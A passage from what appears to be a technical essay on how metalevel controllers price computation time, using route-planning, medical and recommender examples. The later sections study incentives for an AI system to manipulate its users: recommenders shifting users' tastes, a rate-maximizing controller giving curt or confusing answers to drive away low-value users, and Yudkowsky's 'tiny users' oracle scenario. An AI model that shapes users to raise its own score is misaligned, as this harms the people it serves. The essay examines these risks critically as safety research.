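The same essay cites YouTube's recommender as a tool that its makers upgraded into an agent by replacing next-video prediction with a learning algorithm called REINFORCE. It quotes a talk in which the lead author said the change produced YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The New Statesman also reports her saying that the system can "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content.

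The technical paper, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), confirms part of this. It describes a system that treats each recommendation as an action and updates a numerical summary of the user's interests as the user watches. A video that the user doesn't click gets no reward. For a clicked video, the reward reflects the user's total activity over the following 4 to 10 hours. The benefit term therefore counts what a person does for hours after the answer, which is a form of the outcome reading.

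But the paper's live tests don't show what this objective achieved, because Chen and colleagues used the same reward function for both groups in every experiment. They were testing corrections to the learning method, the best of which raised viewing time by 0.85 percent. Their model was also only one of many that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals before users saw them. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

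A second YouTube experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) started from a ranking model that scored videos partly by the user's immediate engagement. They replaced this part of the score with an estimate of the user's total engagement over a period of days, and kept the network's inputs and structure the same. In a three-week test on live traffic, this change alone led users to spend more time per session than the control group.

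That needn't be bad for the user. Ie and colleagues also ran simulations in which people's interest in a topic shifts as they consume it, so the recommender can gain by nudging them toward better material. The strongest long-term version produced about 5 percent more engagement than the short-term one and recommended documents of clearly higher quality. But the researchers built the simulation so that good documents kept users around for longer, which isn't guaranteed on real platforms.

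Engagement is also only a proxy for the outcome users care about. According to the Google Research profile of Minmin Chen, lead author of the 2018 paper, defining a good long-term user experience is an open research problem, so her team looked at whether users return to the platform. Since returns are rare and only weakly connected to any single recommendation, the team proposed optimizing more immediate signals that tend to accompany return visits. The system then optimizes a proxy for returning, which is itself a proxy for the user's benefit.

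None of this shows how much YouTube has changed its users. Platformer's *Rethinking the power of the YouTube algorithm* reports a study that found the far right growing on the site, but not because of its recommendations. The systems of 2018 and 2019 are also out of date. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer describes a model adapted from Google's Gemini that now retrieves videos for YouTube. But the objective has outlasted those systems. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) still trains a recommender on rewards summed over a whole session.

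### Information gain as a substitute

A metalevel controller can score computations by how much uncertainty they remove. The usual score is information gain, the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and equals one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome. Information gain may appeal to a designer who doesn't want to specify decision quality, because the designer only has to choose which quantity's uncertainty to measure, not specify a utility function. However, it can lead a route planner to analyze the coast road even when the result won't improve its choice of route.

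In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) works out when information gain gives the same result as the value of computation, for procedures in which computations matter only through the final decision and the resources they use. The paper proves that information gain equals the benefit of a single further computation when the final decision is a probability forecast scored by logarithmic loss. The best forecast is then the controller's current probabilities, and its expected loss is their entropy. Any expected fall in entropy is therefore an equal fall in expected loss.

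The equality doesn't hold for most other decisions. Tuisov proves that maximizing information gain can select a computation whose value is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available. His example has a fair coin that hardly matters and a biased coin that matters a lot. Suppose the route planner's directions must specify which side of the street the parking entrance is on, with left and right equally likely, and whether a bridge is closed, which has a 10 percent chance. A mistake about the entrance adds six seconds to the trip, and a mistake about the bridge adds 50 minutes.

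Checking the entrance yields one bit of information and checking the bridge yields 0.47 bits, so a planner that maximizes information gain checks the entrance. On average, this saves three seconds, while checking the bridge would have saved five minutes, a hundred times as much. The ratio can be made as large as we like by shrinking the penalty for being on the wrong side of the street.

If the loss depends only on the unknown that the controller is learning about and never exceeds L, the benefit of a computation is at most L × √(I/2), where I is its information gain in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For example, if the worst mistake wastes 50 minutes, a computation that yields 0.02 nats can save at most five minutes on average. A controller can use low information gain as a reason to skip a computation, but high information gain isn't enough to justify running one. Both results apply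 to the next computation by itself, not to later steps that it may make possible.

Information gain also depends on what the controller is supposed to learn about. Tuisov measures information about whatever is relevant to the decision. A controller rewarded for learning about its environment in general would have a preference for knowledge beyond the query. The equality with logarithmic loss also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. In the credit example, the forecast does affect the outcome, so logarithmic loss rewards a forecaster for making the applicant's future more certain.

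### Outcomes or a fixed criterion

The case for scoring outcomes is that they are what users want. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people want to be at their destination, preferably without driving, and that anything else, including good advice about a route, is a surrogate. In the airport example, the outcome planner's driver always catches the flight, while the criterion planner's driver misses it one time in ten. A fixed criterion can also count a success as a failure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* points out that doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it. If the prevention works, the prediction is wrong, and a system scored only on accuracy would score worse for having helped.

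One argument for a fixed criterion is that a designer can check whether it was met. Anyone with the traffic data can verify which road was faster, but judging whether an answer was best for the driver requires knowing what the driver would have done with a different answer. As the YouTube papers show, designers who want good outcomes end up optimizing something they can measure, and a system can raise such a measure by changing the user. A planner with a fixed criterion also doesn't need the driver's past trips and comments, so nobody has to collect them.

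A designer can recover part of the difference by improving the criterion. Suppose the driver asks for a route that takes less than 50 minutes. If the planner scores routes by travel time alone, it recommends the main road immediately, ignores the interchange, and the driver has an 80 percent chance of catching the flight. If the criterion also includes how often an average driver takes the wrong exit, the planner analyzes the back road first and the chance rises to 90 percent. The average driver's error rate is a statistic about the road, fixed before the query, so the objective remains query-scoped. Only a planner that models this particular driver and chooses its words accordingly can gain the last ten percentage points.

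## Where the time cost comes from

The time cost in Russell and Wefald's theory measures a change in the world, not a dislike of effort. Traffic builds up or a patient gets worse while the system computes, so the action it finally takes may be worth less than at the start. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, records how the two values are related, and rearranging that relation gives a definition of the cost:

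C(A, S) = I(A) − U([S, A])

The time cost of a computation S is I(A) − U([S, A]), where I(A) is the utility of taking action A now and U([S, A]) is the utility of taking it after S. The cost is zero if the action would be worth just as much later, and negative if it would be worth more. Suppose a traveler asks which train ticket to buy. The fare will drop from $40 to $30 in six minutes, and the traveler doesn't mind waiting. If utility is minus the price paid, a six-minute analysis has a time cost of −40 − (−30), or −10, so the delay counts in its favor. A controller that penalized thinking for its own sake would still count those six minutes against the analysis.

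### From C(A, S) to a fixed price

A controller that used C(A, S) directly would need a separate value for every action-computation pair. Russell and Wefald's two simplifications avoid this, but each can fail.

The first simplification replaces C(A, S) with a cost C(S) that is the same for every action. This holds for the driver's three roads, since leaving a minute later means arriving a minute later on any of them. It would fail if one route used a ferry that leaves in five minutes. Where it holds, the controller can rank actions by their intrinsic utility and subtract the cost once.

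The second step, which replaces C(S) with TC(|S|), a cost that depends only on duration, would fail if one analysis drained the phone battery that the driver needs for directions, or sent requests to a paid data service. Two analyses could then both take six seconds but have quite different costs.

Hay and colleagues go further and assign the same cost, c, to every computation. They call this a simplification and refer readers to Harada (1997) for the precise conditions under which it is valid. *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, Harada's paper, studies learning problems that end after a limited time. It keeps time as an explicit part of the environment, so a model can include actions of random duration.

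One set of sufficient conditions follows from Russell and Wefald's own formulas. Besides the two simplifications, every unit of time must cost the same amount, r, and every computation must take the same time on average, d, whatever the earlier results were. If a controller runs N computations with durations d₁ to d_N, its expected total cost is then:

E[r(d₁ + … + d_N)] = r × d × E[N]

This equals the expected cost in Hay and colleagues' Theorem 4, with c = r × d. Durations can vary at random without making the fixed cost wrong. But if complicated chess positions take longer to examine than simple ones, a fixed cost is too low for the complicated ones. A deadline also makes a fixed cost inaccurate, because the cost of a minute then depends on how many minutes are left. Hay and colleagues note that a designer can handle this case by adding the elapsed time, or the total cost so far, to the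 state of the decision process.

### When delay changes which action is best

The first simplification matters most when actions lose value at different rates. Suppose a medical tool must recommend one of two treatments. Treatment A is worth 0.9 if given now, and treatment B is worth 0.8. A works best early in the illness, so it loses 0.2 over the next ten minutes, while B loses nothing. If the tool computes for ten minutes and gains no information about either treatment, A is worth 0.7 and B is still worth 0.8. The tool should now recommend B, which leaves the patient 0.1 worse off than getting A at the start.

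A single time cost cannot represent this, because subtracting the same number from both treatments leaves A ahead. A controller that did so would still recommend A after ten minutes, when A is worth only 0.7.

A single cost can also lead to the wrong decision about whether to think at all. Suppose a four-minute analysis would show whether B is worth 1 or 0.6 for this patient, and the two are equally likely. If A loses value steadily, it is worth 0.82 after four minutes. The tool would then choose B half the time, for a utility of 1, and A the other half, for 0.82. The average is 0.91, slightly better than giving A immediately.

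Without delay, the analysis would have a benefit of 0.05. The controller should subtract 0.04 for the four minutes the analysis takes, because the delay does harm only in the half of cases that end with treatment A. If it subtracted A's full loss of 0.08, it would skip the analysis. If it subtracted nothing, because B loses nothing, it would run the analysis even if it took ten minutes, and the average would fall to 0.85. To calculate the correct amount, the controller needs a model of the patient that estimates how fast A loses its value and how likely the analysis is to end in A.

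*Reflection and action under scarce resources* examines a more realistic case, in which a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing and an automated assistant must decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no treatment, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she isn't, an unnecessary ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia.

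The assistant should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, p*, at which both choices have the same expected utility. Let b be how much a ventilator helps a patient who needs it, and h how much it harms one who doesn't. Then:

p* = h / (h + b)

The paper assumes that delay reduces b but doesn't affect a patient who doesn't need the ventilator, so h stays the same. The threshold therefore rises while the assistant computes. For example, if h is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the threshold is 0.25. If a delay halves b to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.4. A patient with a 30 percent probability of respiratory failure should get the ventilator at first, but not after the delay, even if the assistant has learned nothing about her in the meantime.

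The paper's general formula includes time in the utility of each decision and compares the decisions as they will stand when the computation ends. The paper treats "benefit minus cost" as a special case, valid only if the two components combine by addition.

### Rates, deadlines and discounts

A designer who uses a separate time cost has to decide how it grows. The simplest choice is a constant rate, as for a driver who just wants to arrive soon. Each minute then adds the same amount, so the controller can ignore how long it has already been computing.

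With a deadline, delay does no harm up to a certain moment and a great deal of harm after it. A driver who is 40 minutes from the airport and has 50 minutes until check-in closes can wait ten minutes and still arrive in time. A two-minute analysis is harmless at the start of those ten minutes but makes the driver miss the flight if it begins at the end of them, so the controller must keep track of the time.

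Tuisov distinguishes penalizing computation from limiting it. Under priced computation, each step carries a penalty of λτ, where τ is the amount of the resource used and λ is its price. Under a fixed budget, there is no penalty, but the controller can run only computations that fit into the remaining budget. It has no reason to stop while one of these might improve its choice even slightly, so the only restraint is the budget it was given. Tuisov also describes exact search, in which the controller may stop only when it has established that its answer is correct. The price can then affect which computations it runs to reach the answer, but can't make it accept a worse answer to save time.

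Delay can also reduce utility by a proportion. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, multiplies the value of a result by a factor D that falls from one towards zero as time passes. If D is 0.5, a treatment worth 0.9 falls to 0.45 and one worth 0.8 falls to 0.4. The better treatment loses more, so the cost depends on the action and the first simplification fails. But applying the same discount to two positive values never reverses their ranking, so it couldn't represent treatments A and B either. Horvitz keeps the discount independent of the probabilities and outcomes for simplicity, but says that in reality it may depend on them.

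### Horvitz's two components and the Protos measurements

Eric Horvitz divides the total, or comprehensive, value of a computation into two components. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action or result available. The inference-related value is the loss that comes from computing.

This second component is broader than time cost. Horvitz's examples include the cost a physician attributes to a delayed decision and the cost of not understanding why the machine recommends something. Both are losses to the person who relies on the computation. Horvitz allows this "agent" to be a robot or another part of a computer system, but in his medical examples the values come from physicians, and finishing early has no separate value for the program.

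The size of the discount can determine which method of reasoning is best. Horvitz compares a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on a probability with one that estimates it by random simulation. Simulation improves faster at first, but bounding eventually gives a more precise result. A third option, a stored default rule, is available almost immediately but never improves. Horvitz compares them with curves, but invented figures can show the same pattern. Suppose bounding takes ten minutes and gives a result worth 0.9, simulation takes two minutes and gives 0.7, and the default rule gives 0.5 at once.

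| Value lost per minute | Bounding | Simulation | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 30 percent | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Bounding is best for a stable patient, simulation for one whose oxygen level is falling, and the default rule for one whose blood pressure has suddenly collapsed. The methods and the medical question are the same in every row, so the correct amount of reasoning changes only because the discount does.

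Horvitz and his colleagues pursued these ideas in a project called Protos, which *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* describes as a system built to explore the ideal control of inference by reasoners with limited abilities. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* reports measurements on a network of 37 linked propositions about the condition of intensive-care patients. To find a probability in such a network, the researchers' program divided the calculation into easier subproblems, solved the most useful ones first and gave tighter bounds on the probability after each one. One way of dividing this network produced 144 subproblems.

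In a typical run, the gap between the upper and lower bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a 17-megahertz processor, so it was about 0.25 after 72 seconds. Solving all 144 subproblems at roughly 12 seconds each would have taken almost 29 minutes.

The assistant doesn't need a precise probability if both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold p* is 0.4 after 72 seconds, and the bounds are 0.45 and 0.70. The rest of the calculation can't bring the probability below 0.4, so the patient would wait more than 27 minutes for a number that wouldn't improve her treatment. The paper reports that, for sample calculations and sets of utility estimates, the program could settle the decision well before it finished the calculation.

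This is good evidence that a controller can save a lot of time by stopping early, but much weaker evidence about whether the time cost was right. The researchers measured how fast the bounds narrowed, which determines the benefit of further computation. They took the harm from each minute's delay from utility estimates. They also tested updates from single pieces of evidence and called their results preliminary.

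### Who sets the cost

A designer can choose a constant time cost. Callaway and colleagues do this in the problems they study, where every computation has the same cost λ and stopping has no cost. Developers also set a cost of this kind when they penalize long reasoning while training language models.

Russell set the time cost in his Othello tests to match each opponent's strength, rather than basing it on an estimate of the value of time. The games began from randomly generated positions, and the two programs took turns playing black. Against a standard search two moves deep, each program won eight games, but Russell's examined 9,280 positions and its opponent 44,866. Russell's program was therefore roughly five times as efficient, compared with the sixtyfold advantage against the six-move search.

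In these tests, the time cost controls how well Russell's program plays. If he had lowered it, the program would have searched more and probably won more often. The value he chose reflects how well the opponent played, so it can't be used to decide how long a human player should have to wait for a move. The comparison also counts only positions, which leaves out the time the program spent deciding which ones to examine.

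The user can supply the cost instead. In Horvitz's example, an experienced physician has stated in advance how quickly a result loses its value in a particular type of emergency. Horvitz suggests storing such judgments in a "resource base", which lists the costs of delay in typical situations. These figures come from people who know what delay does to patients, but a patient may get worse faster than is typical for her type of emergency. Users can also misstate their preferences, as when someone marks every question as urgent and gets hasty answers to the difficult ones.

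Finally, the controller can estimate the cost itself, from a patient's monitors or a driver's calendar. Of these methods, only this one can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw, and treatments A and B show why that can matter. But it requires data about the user and a model of how the situation will develop, and computing the estimate adds to the delay.

The driver who has to wait ten minutes for a friend loses no time while the planner runs a six-minute traffic analysis. A planner that counts every minute of computation as a minute lost still rejects the analysis, because it would save only five minutes on average. The trip then takes five minutes longer, on average, than it needed to. The planner would run the analysis if the driver told it there was no hurry. It could also infer this from the driver's messages, but it would have to read them. For an occasional route query, asking the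 driver seems clearly better. There is a stronger case for letting the controller estimate how much a delay matters in intensive care, where a patient may be unable to answer and her condition can change within seconds.

### A price and the preferences behind it

The correct time cost of a computation depends on much more than the query. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the time cost of another step will depend on the cost of GPUs, the processors that run neural networks, as well as on economic activity and how useful the results are to people. It also depends on the value of the other queries that the same processors could answer. One might conclude that any controller with a correct time cost has preferences about all these things.

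A controller's objective can include a price for time without including the preferences that set that price. Suppose a company pays 0.1 cents per second for a processor and values a waiting driver's time at 0.5 cents per second. It gives its route planner the total, 0.6 cents per second, as a fixed price. If the processor then becomes twice as expensive, the company is worse off, but the planner's score for the same answer after the same delay doesn't change. The company's preference for cheaper processors is therefore not part of the planner's objective.

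The planner can't work out the company's preferences from the time cost. A time cost of 0.6 could come from an expensive processor and a driver who is in no hurry, or from a cheap processor and a driver who is. A system with enough general knowledge might guess how the company arrived at the figure, but the guess wouldn't affect its score. If the company later raises the time cost to 0.7, the planner will compute somewhat less. Its behavior follows the company's preferences even though its objective covers only the quality of the answer and the number of seconds used.

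A cost function that the user states before the computation begins also keeps the objective query-scoped, as long as the benefit term is query-scoped. A deadline in the function does carry information about the user, such as when the driver has to leave, but once the function is fixed, the score depends only on the answer and the time taken.

A controller that scores itself on the actual loss from delay has a world-directed objective, like the outcome planner, because a slow planner's score rises if the airline postpones the flight. A designer can avoid this by having the planner estimate the loss once, from information it already has, and scoring it on that estimate. The planner still needs information about the flight, but later changes to the flight don't affect its score.

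In Russell and Wefald's theory, the time cost is a difference between two values of the utility function, so it can't introduce a preference that wasn't already in that function. The medical tool's time cost concerns the patient's health because its utility function does. If the function covered only the wording of the recommendation, the patient's decline would not affect the time cost. In practical systems, however, a designer may introduce an unintended preference by adding a cost from another source, such as the market price of computing power, and letting it vary while the controller runs.

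A fixed time cost keeps the objective narrow but makes it less accurate. The consequences of delay change, so somebody has to revise the figure, and between revisions the controller will compute too much or too little. The figure is also the same for the driver with a flight to catch and the driver waiting for a friend. In most question-answering tools, these errors probably waste some seconds, but in the ventilator case they could lead to recommending the wrong treatment.

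The designer's choice of unit for the time penalty also matters. A fixed penalty per second gives the controller an instrumental preference for faster hardware, since the same computation would take fewer seconds. Hay and colleagues apply the penalty per computation, so a faster machine would not change the score for the same sequence of computations. However, a controller with this objective has no reason to stop sooner when the machine is overloaded and each step takes ten times as long, even though the user is still waiting.

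## When the objective covers many queries

So far, the controller has answered one query and then stopped. A working tool answers many, often on the same processors, and a designer may score its controller on all of them together. The horizon is the time or number of queries over which the controller's objective is summed. Lengthening it changes how much a computation counts against the objective, and can also give the controller a reason to prefer some future queries to others.

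### Two queries and four trials

In the earlier two-option problem, a program chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate it can only learn about from simulated trials. Suppose two users each bring such a problem. A success is worth 1 to the first user and 10 to the second. The program can run four trials in total and must decide in advance how to divide them between the two problems.

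| Trials for the first and second user | Gain for the first | Gain for the second | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best plan gives one trial to the first user and three to the second. A second trial for the first user would take away the second user's third trial, which is worth 0.17. That 0.17 is the opportunity cost of the first user's second trial, the value of the best other use of the same computing power. It applies even though trials are free and delay does no harm.

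In this case the first user loses nothing compared with an even split, since a second trial wouldn't have helped. With only three trials, the best plan gives all of them to the second user. The first user then gets a guess that succeeds 50 percent of the time, when one trial would have raised this to 58 percent. If the second user's stakes had been 4 instead of 10, the program would have given the first user one trial. The quality of one user's answer therefore depends on how much another user's question matters.

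A fixed penalty per trial can produce the same allocation as the budget. If each trial carries a penalty of 0.05 and the program considers each query separately, it runs one trial for the first user and three for the second, as in the best plan for four trials. The penalty enters the calculation in the same way as the fixed cost c in Hay and colleagues' decision process.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, use this idea to divide a fixed number of tokens, the units of text that a language model generates, among many queries. If φᵢ(t) is the benefit of spending t tokens on query i, and λ is the price of a token, each query should get the number of tokens that maximizes

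φᵢ(t) − λt

This objective is again the benefit minus a penalty for time, but here the penalty per token, λ, depends on the other queries. The program raises λ if the queries together would use more tokens than the budget allows, and lowers it if they would use fewer. Each query that gets any tokens then stops where one more token would add exactly λ to the benefit. For some queries, the total penalty exceeds the benefit at every length, so they get no tokens, which Wan and colleagues call "rational abandonment".

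### Shared budgets in language models

*When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) describes dividing a fixed budget unevenly between queries as well established for language models. The objective is usually an explicit sum over the queries. For example, *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) maximizes the fraction of queries that the system answers correctly within a total budget. In the version given by *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the budget is the only constraint that connects the queries, so without it each query could be optimized separately.

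An early system of this kind comes from Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*. They trained a small model to predict, before the language model has answered a query, how much each further attempt would help. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the system can recognize a correct answer, then after b attempts the next one adds

p(1 − p)ᵇ

If each attempt at an easy question has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, the first four attempts add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 to the chance of at least one correct answer. For a hard question with p = 0.1, the first attempt adds 0.1. A system with four attempts should therefore use three on the easy question and one on the hard one. It should use none on a question with p = 0, and Damani and colleagues suggest that it could reply "I don't know" and use the attempts on other questions.

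On mathematics problems, the method matched the success rate of an even split with 25 to 50 percent less computation when the budget was eight or more attempts per question. It did worse on programming problems, half of which the model could never solve. If the predictor gave one of these unsolvable problems a 1 percent chance of success, many attempts at it seemed worthwhile. At high budgets, the version that allocated attempts separately for each batch did worse than an even split. The objective was sound in this case, but the controller wasted its budget because it misestimated the benefit of more computation.

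Damani and colleagues assign attempts greedily, giving each one to the query where it adds most. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out that this gives the best division when each attempt on a query adds less than the one before. In the two-option problem, a second trial adds nothing but a third does. A greedy program would therefore stop after giving each user one trial, even though two more would help. Gains can also be delayed in language model reasoning. Wan and colleagues found that attempts at a hard problem consistently fail unless the model writes enough to reach a solution. Their method predicts how much writing is needed, and they report up to three times the accuracy of an even split when tokens are scarce.

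Dividing deliberation time optimally across several problems can be hard even with good predictions. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves a hardness result for this task, so a practical controller will often have to approximate.

### The price of time in a continuing stream

A service that runs continuously has no fixed batch to divide. Suppose new queries are always waiting, so that every second spent on one query delays the rest. Let G be the score for the final choice on a query and T the time the query takes. The long-run average reward rate of a policy is

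ρ = E[G] / E[T]

Let ρ* be the highest rate that any policy can reach. No policy can have an E[G] greater than ρ*E[T], and the best policy makes the two equal. The policy with the highest rate is therefore also the one that maximizes

E[G − ρ*T]

for each query. This is the quality of the choice minus a time cost of ρ* per second, so the opportunity cost of a second is what the controller earns in an average second. The controller should stop computing when nothing more it could do on this query has an expected gain per second above ρ*.

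Suppose reading a question and writing the answer takes ten seconds, and running a trial takes one second. If every query is a two-option problem with stakes of 1, the best policy runs one trial per query and earns 0.583 in 11 seconds, or 0.053 per second. The first trial is worth running because it gains 0.083 in one second. Running a second trial, and a third if the first two disagree, would gain only about 0.0125 per second.

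Now suppose that half the queries have stakes of 10. The best policy runs one trial on each of these and none on the others, and its rate rises to 0.30 per second. A trial on a small query still gains 0.083, but that no longer justifies the time it takes, so users with small queries get worse answers when other users start asking more important questions.

In a stream, the best policy also depends on where the score's zero point is set. For a single query, scoring the full value of the choice and scoring only the improvement over the default lead to the same policy. In the stream with stakes of 1, a controller scored on full value earns 0.5 even for an immediate guess, which favors moving on quickly. If it is scored only on improvement, guesses earn nothing. The policy from the earlier example that averages 2.8 trials then earns 0.0082 per second, compared with 0.0076 for the single-trial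 policy, so the controller would spend longer on each query and answer fewer people.

Much of the work on this rule concerns animals. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modeled a rat that chooses both what to do, such as pressing a lever for food, and how long to take over it. Acting faster takes more effort, which they represent as a cost of C/τ for an action that lasts τ seconds. Acting slowly costs ρτ, the reward the rat could otherwise have earned in that time. In the simplest reward schedules, the sum of the two is lowest at

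τ = √(C/ρ)

If the reward rate quadruples, the rat should take half as long over everything it does. This includes grooming, which earns no food but delays the rat's return to the lever. The model explains why hungry rats, for whom each pellet is worth more, do everything faster.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, also count the reward an animal forgoes while it thinks. Their simulated animal can act on a quick habit or spend a fixed time planning. It plans only if the value of perfect information about an action exceeds the average reward rate multiplied by the planning time. It estimates this rate with a moving average of its recent rewards.

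Such an average has the advantage of following changing conditions. Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie (2022), in *Performance-gated deliberation*, simulated an animal that must decide when to leave one patch of food for another. One program learned a value for each patch, and its performance could fall back to its starting level when the researchers shuffled the patches. A simpler program stopped when the reward it had given up by spending time reached the reward it expected to lose by deciding immediately, and the shuffle didn't affect it. The researchers designed the task so that the simpler rule was optimal, so the comparison favors it.

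The biology is less settled than the mathematics, though a designer can use the stopping rule whether or not brains do. Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate. A later experiment on healthy volunteers, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), challenges this. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* cites many studies in which people and animals seem to weigh better decisions against the time they take, and some that dispute this.

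### Changing which queries arrive

The derivation of ρ* assumed that the same mix of queries arrives whatever the controller does. In the mixed stream, the controller earns 0.30 per second. If the users with small queries left and users with large queries took their places, it would earn 0.53. A controller that maximizes its rate therefore has an incentive to drive away users with small queries, for instance by giving them curt or confusing answers.

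This is true even if the controller scores each answer against a fixed criterion. In the airport example, a planner scored on whether it named the fastest road could not raise its score by influencing the driver. If its score is the sum over all future queries, it can raise the total by influencing the driver to come back with easier questions. The summed objective is therefore world-directed, even though each term is query-scoped.

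The strength of the incentive depends on the horizon. Suppose a curt answer lowers the controller's score by 0.05 on the current query but raises it by 0.01 on each later one. The curt answer increases the total score only if the horizon includes more than five later queries. If the controller instead multiplies the score by a further factor of γ with each successive query, the later queries add 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ), so the curt answer increases the total if γ is above 5/6. A one-time loss of any finite size doesn't change a long-run average, so a controller that maximizes that average would accept the loss in exchange for any lasting improvement, however small.

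Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning programs act on incentives of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a program causes in its own future inputs. In their example, a news recommender scored on predicting what users will click can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the program does not learn to follow it.

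In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1, so always defecting earns −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. They trained the program to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect, and any sustained cooperation means it is improving its own future situation. In a second test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, that prediction gets worse, but the other number becomes easier to predict in the next round.

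With ordinary training, programs almost never followed the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, programs often failed both tests. The reward was the same, but the selection step favored copies whose earlier moves had given them better conditions.

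To isolate the effect of the horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced this selection step with REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube used, and had it maximize the sum of the last T rewards. The programs cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Setting the horizon to one round wasn't always enough. Population-based training still led to cooperation when it selected after every round. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed in three of five runs, though it had no selection step, no model of the future and no weight on future rewards. In those runs it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, as if it were investing in later rounds. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, even though it earns less in any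 given round.

Another experiment used a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained. Population-based training increased drift only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Less accurate ones caused less drift than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

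This simulation shows that a different training procedure can increase the change in users while the performance measure stays the same. Krueger and colleagues stress that it can't show how much real recommenders change their users, because they built the drift into it. They also tried moving each program between copies of its environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

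### Tiny users asking tiny questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, described an extreme version of this incentive in his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He was responding to proposals for an "oracle", a superintelligent system that would only answer questions. He wrote that a naive version might end in a "universe tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions" and receiving quick answers that take little computation.

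A metalevel controller's objective may add up a positive score for every query answered and subtract a penalty for computation. Easy questions add the most score for the least computation, and more users ask more questions. The objective is therefore highest when there are as many easy questions as possible, regardless of who asks them or why.

Other objectives create different incentives. If the score is the average per query, easy questions still help, but the controller has no reason to increase their number. If the score is a total of penalties for errors and time, the best possible total is zero. The controller gets that total when nobody asks anything, so it would do best to discourage users from asking questions.

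The outcome also needs a long horizon, because making new users takes time and effort, and only later queries could make up for that. The system also needs some way to affect who asks what. A controller that can only choose which trial to simulate has almost no such influence, while one that words the answers can have some effect on whether its users return. Filling the universe with users would take far greater powers than either controller has.

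Yudkowsky mainly argues in the essay that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, including which problem-solving strategies to use and what information to acquire. But a goal of answering the current question well is enough for that. The tiny users appear only if the system also values answering future questions. Somebody would have to add that second goal, by summing the score over queries or through a training process with the same effect.

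### Sharing a budget without modeling users

Adding up scores over several queries doesn't have to create this incentive. The program that divided four trials between two users needed information about their stakes and how much each trial would help, but not about how either user would react to the answer. Damani and colleagues' predictor uses the language model's internal representation of the query, and the moving average in Keramati and colleagues' model uses only past rewards. A reasonable reply to Yudkowsky is that a controller can share computing power efficiently without any model of users, and so without any plan to change them.

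In a fixed batch, all the queries arrive before the controller divides its budget, and the score covers only those queries, so no answer can change which queries count. This objective is wider than one for a single query, because the controller must weigh one user's answer against another's, but it gives the controller no reason to influence what anyone asks next.

In a continuing stream of queries, the controller's objective depends on how it treats the average reward rate. An operator can measure the rate, hold it fixed, and score each query separately, subtracting the rate for each second of computation. The controller then takes the mix of queries as given, as the performatively stable forecaster does with its data. If the controller is scored on the rate itself, it can raise its score by changing the mix of queries, so it resembles the performatively optimal forecaster. The two controllers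 may stop computing at the same moment on every query, and they differ only when an answer could affect who asks next.

The Q-learning runs show that leaving out a model of users isn't a sufficient safeguard in a stream of queries, because the training data can still depend on the program's earlier moves. The reply is safest when a controller learns from queries that its answers could not have influenced, such as a set collected before deployment.

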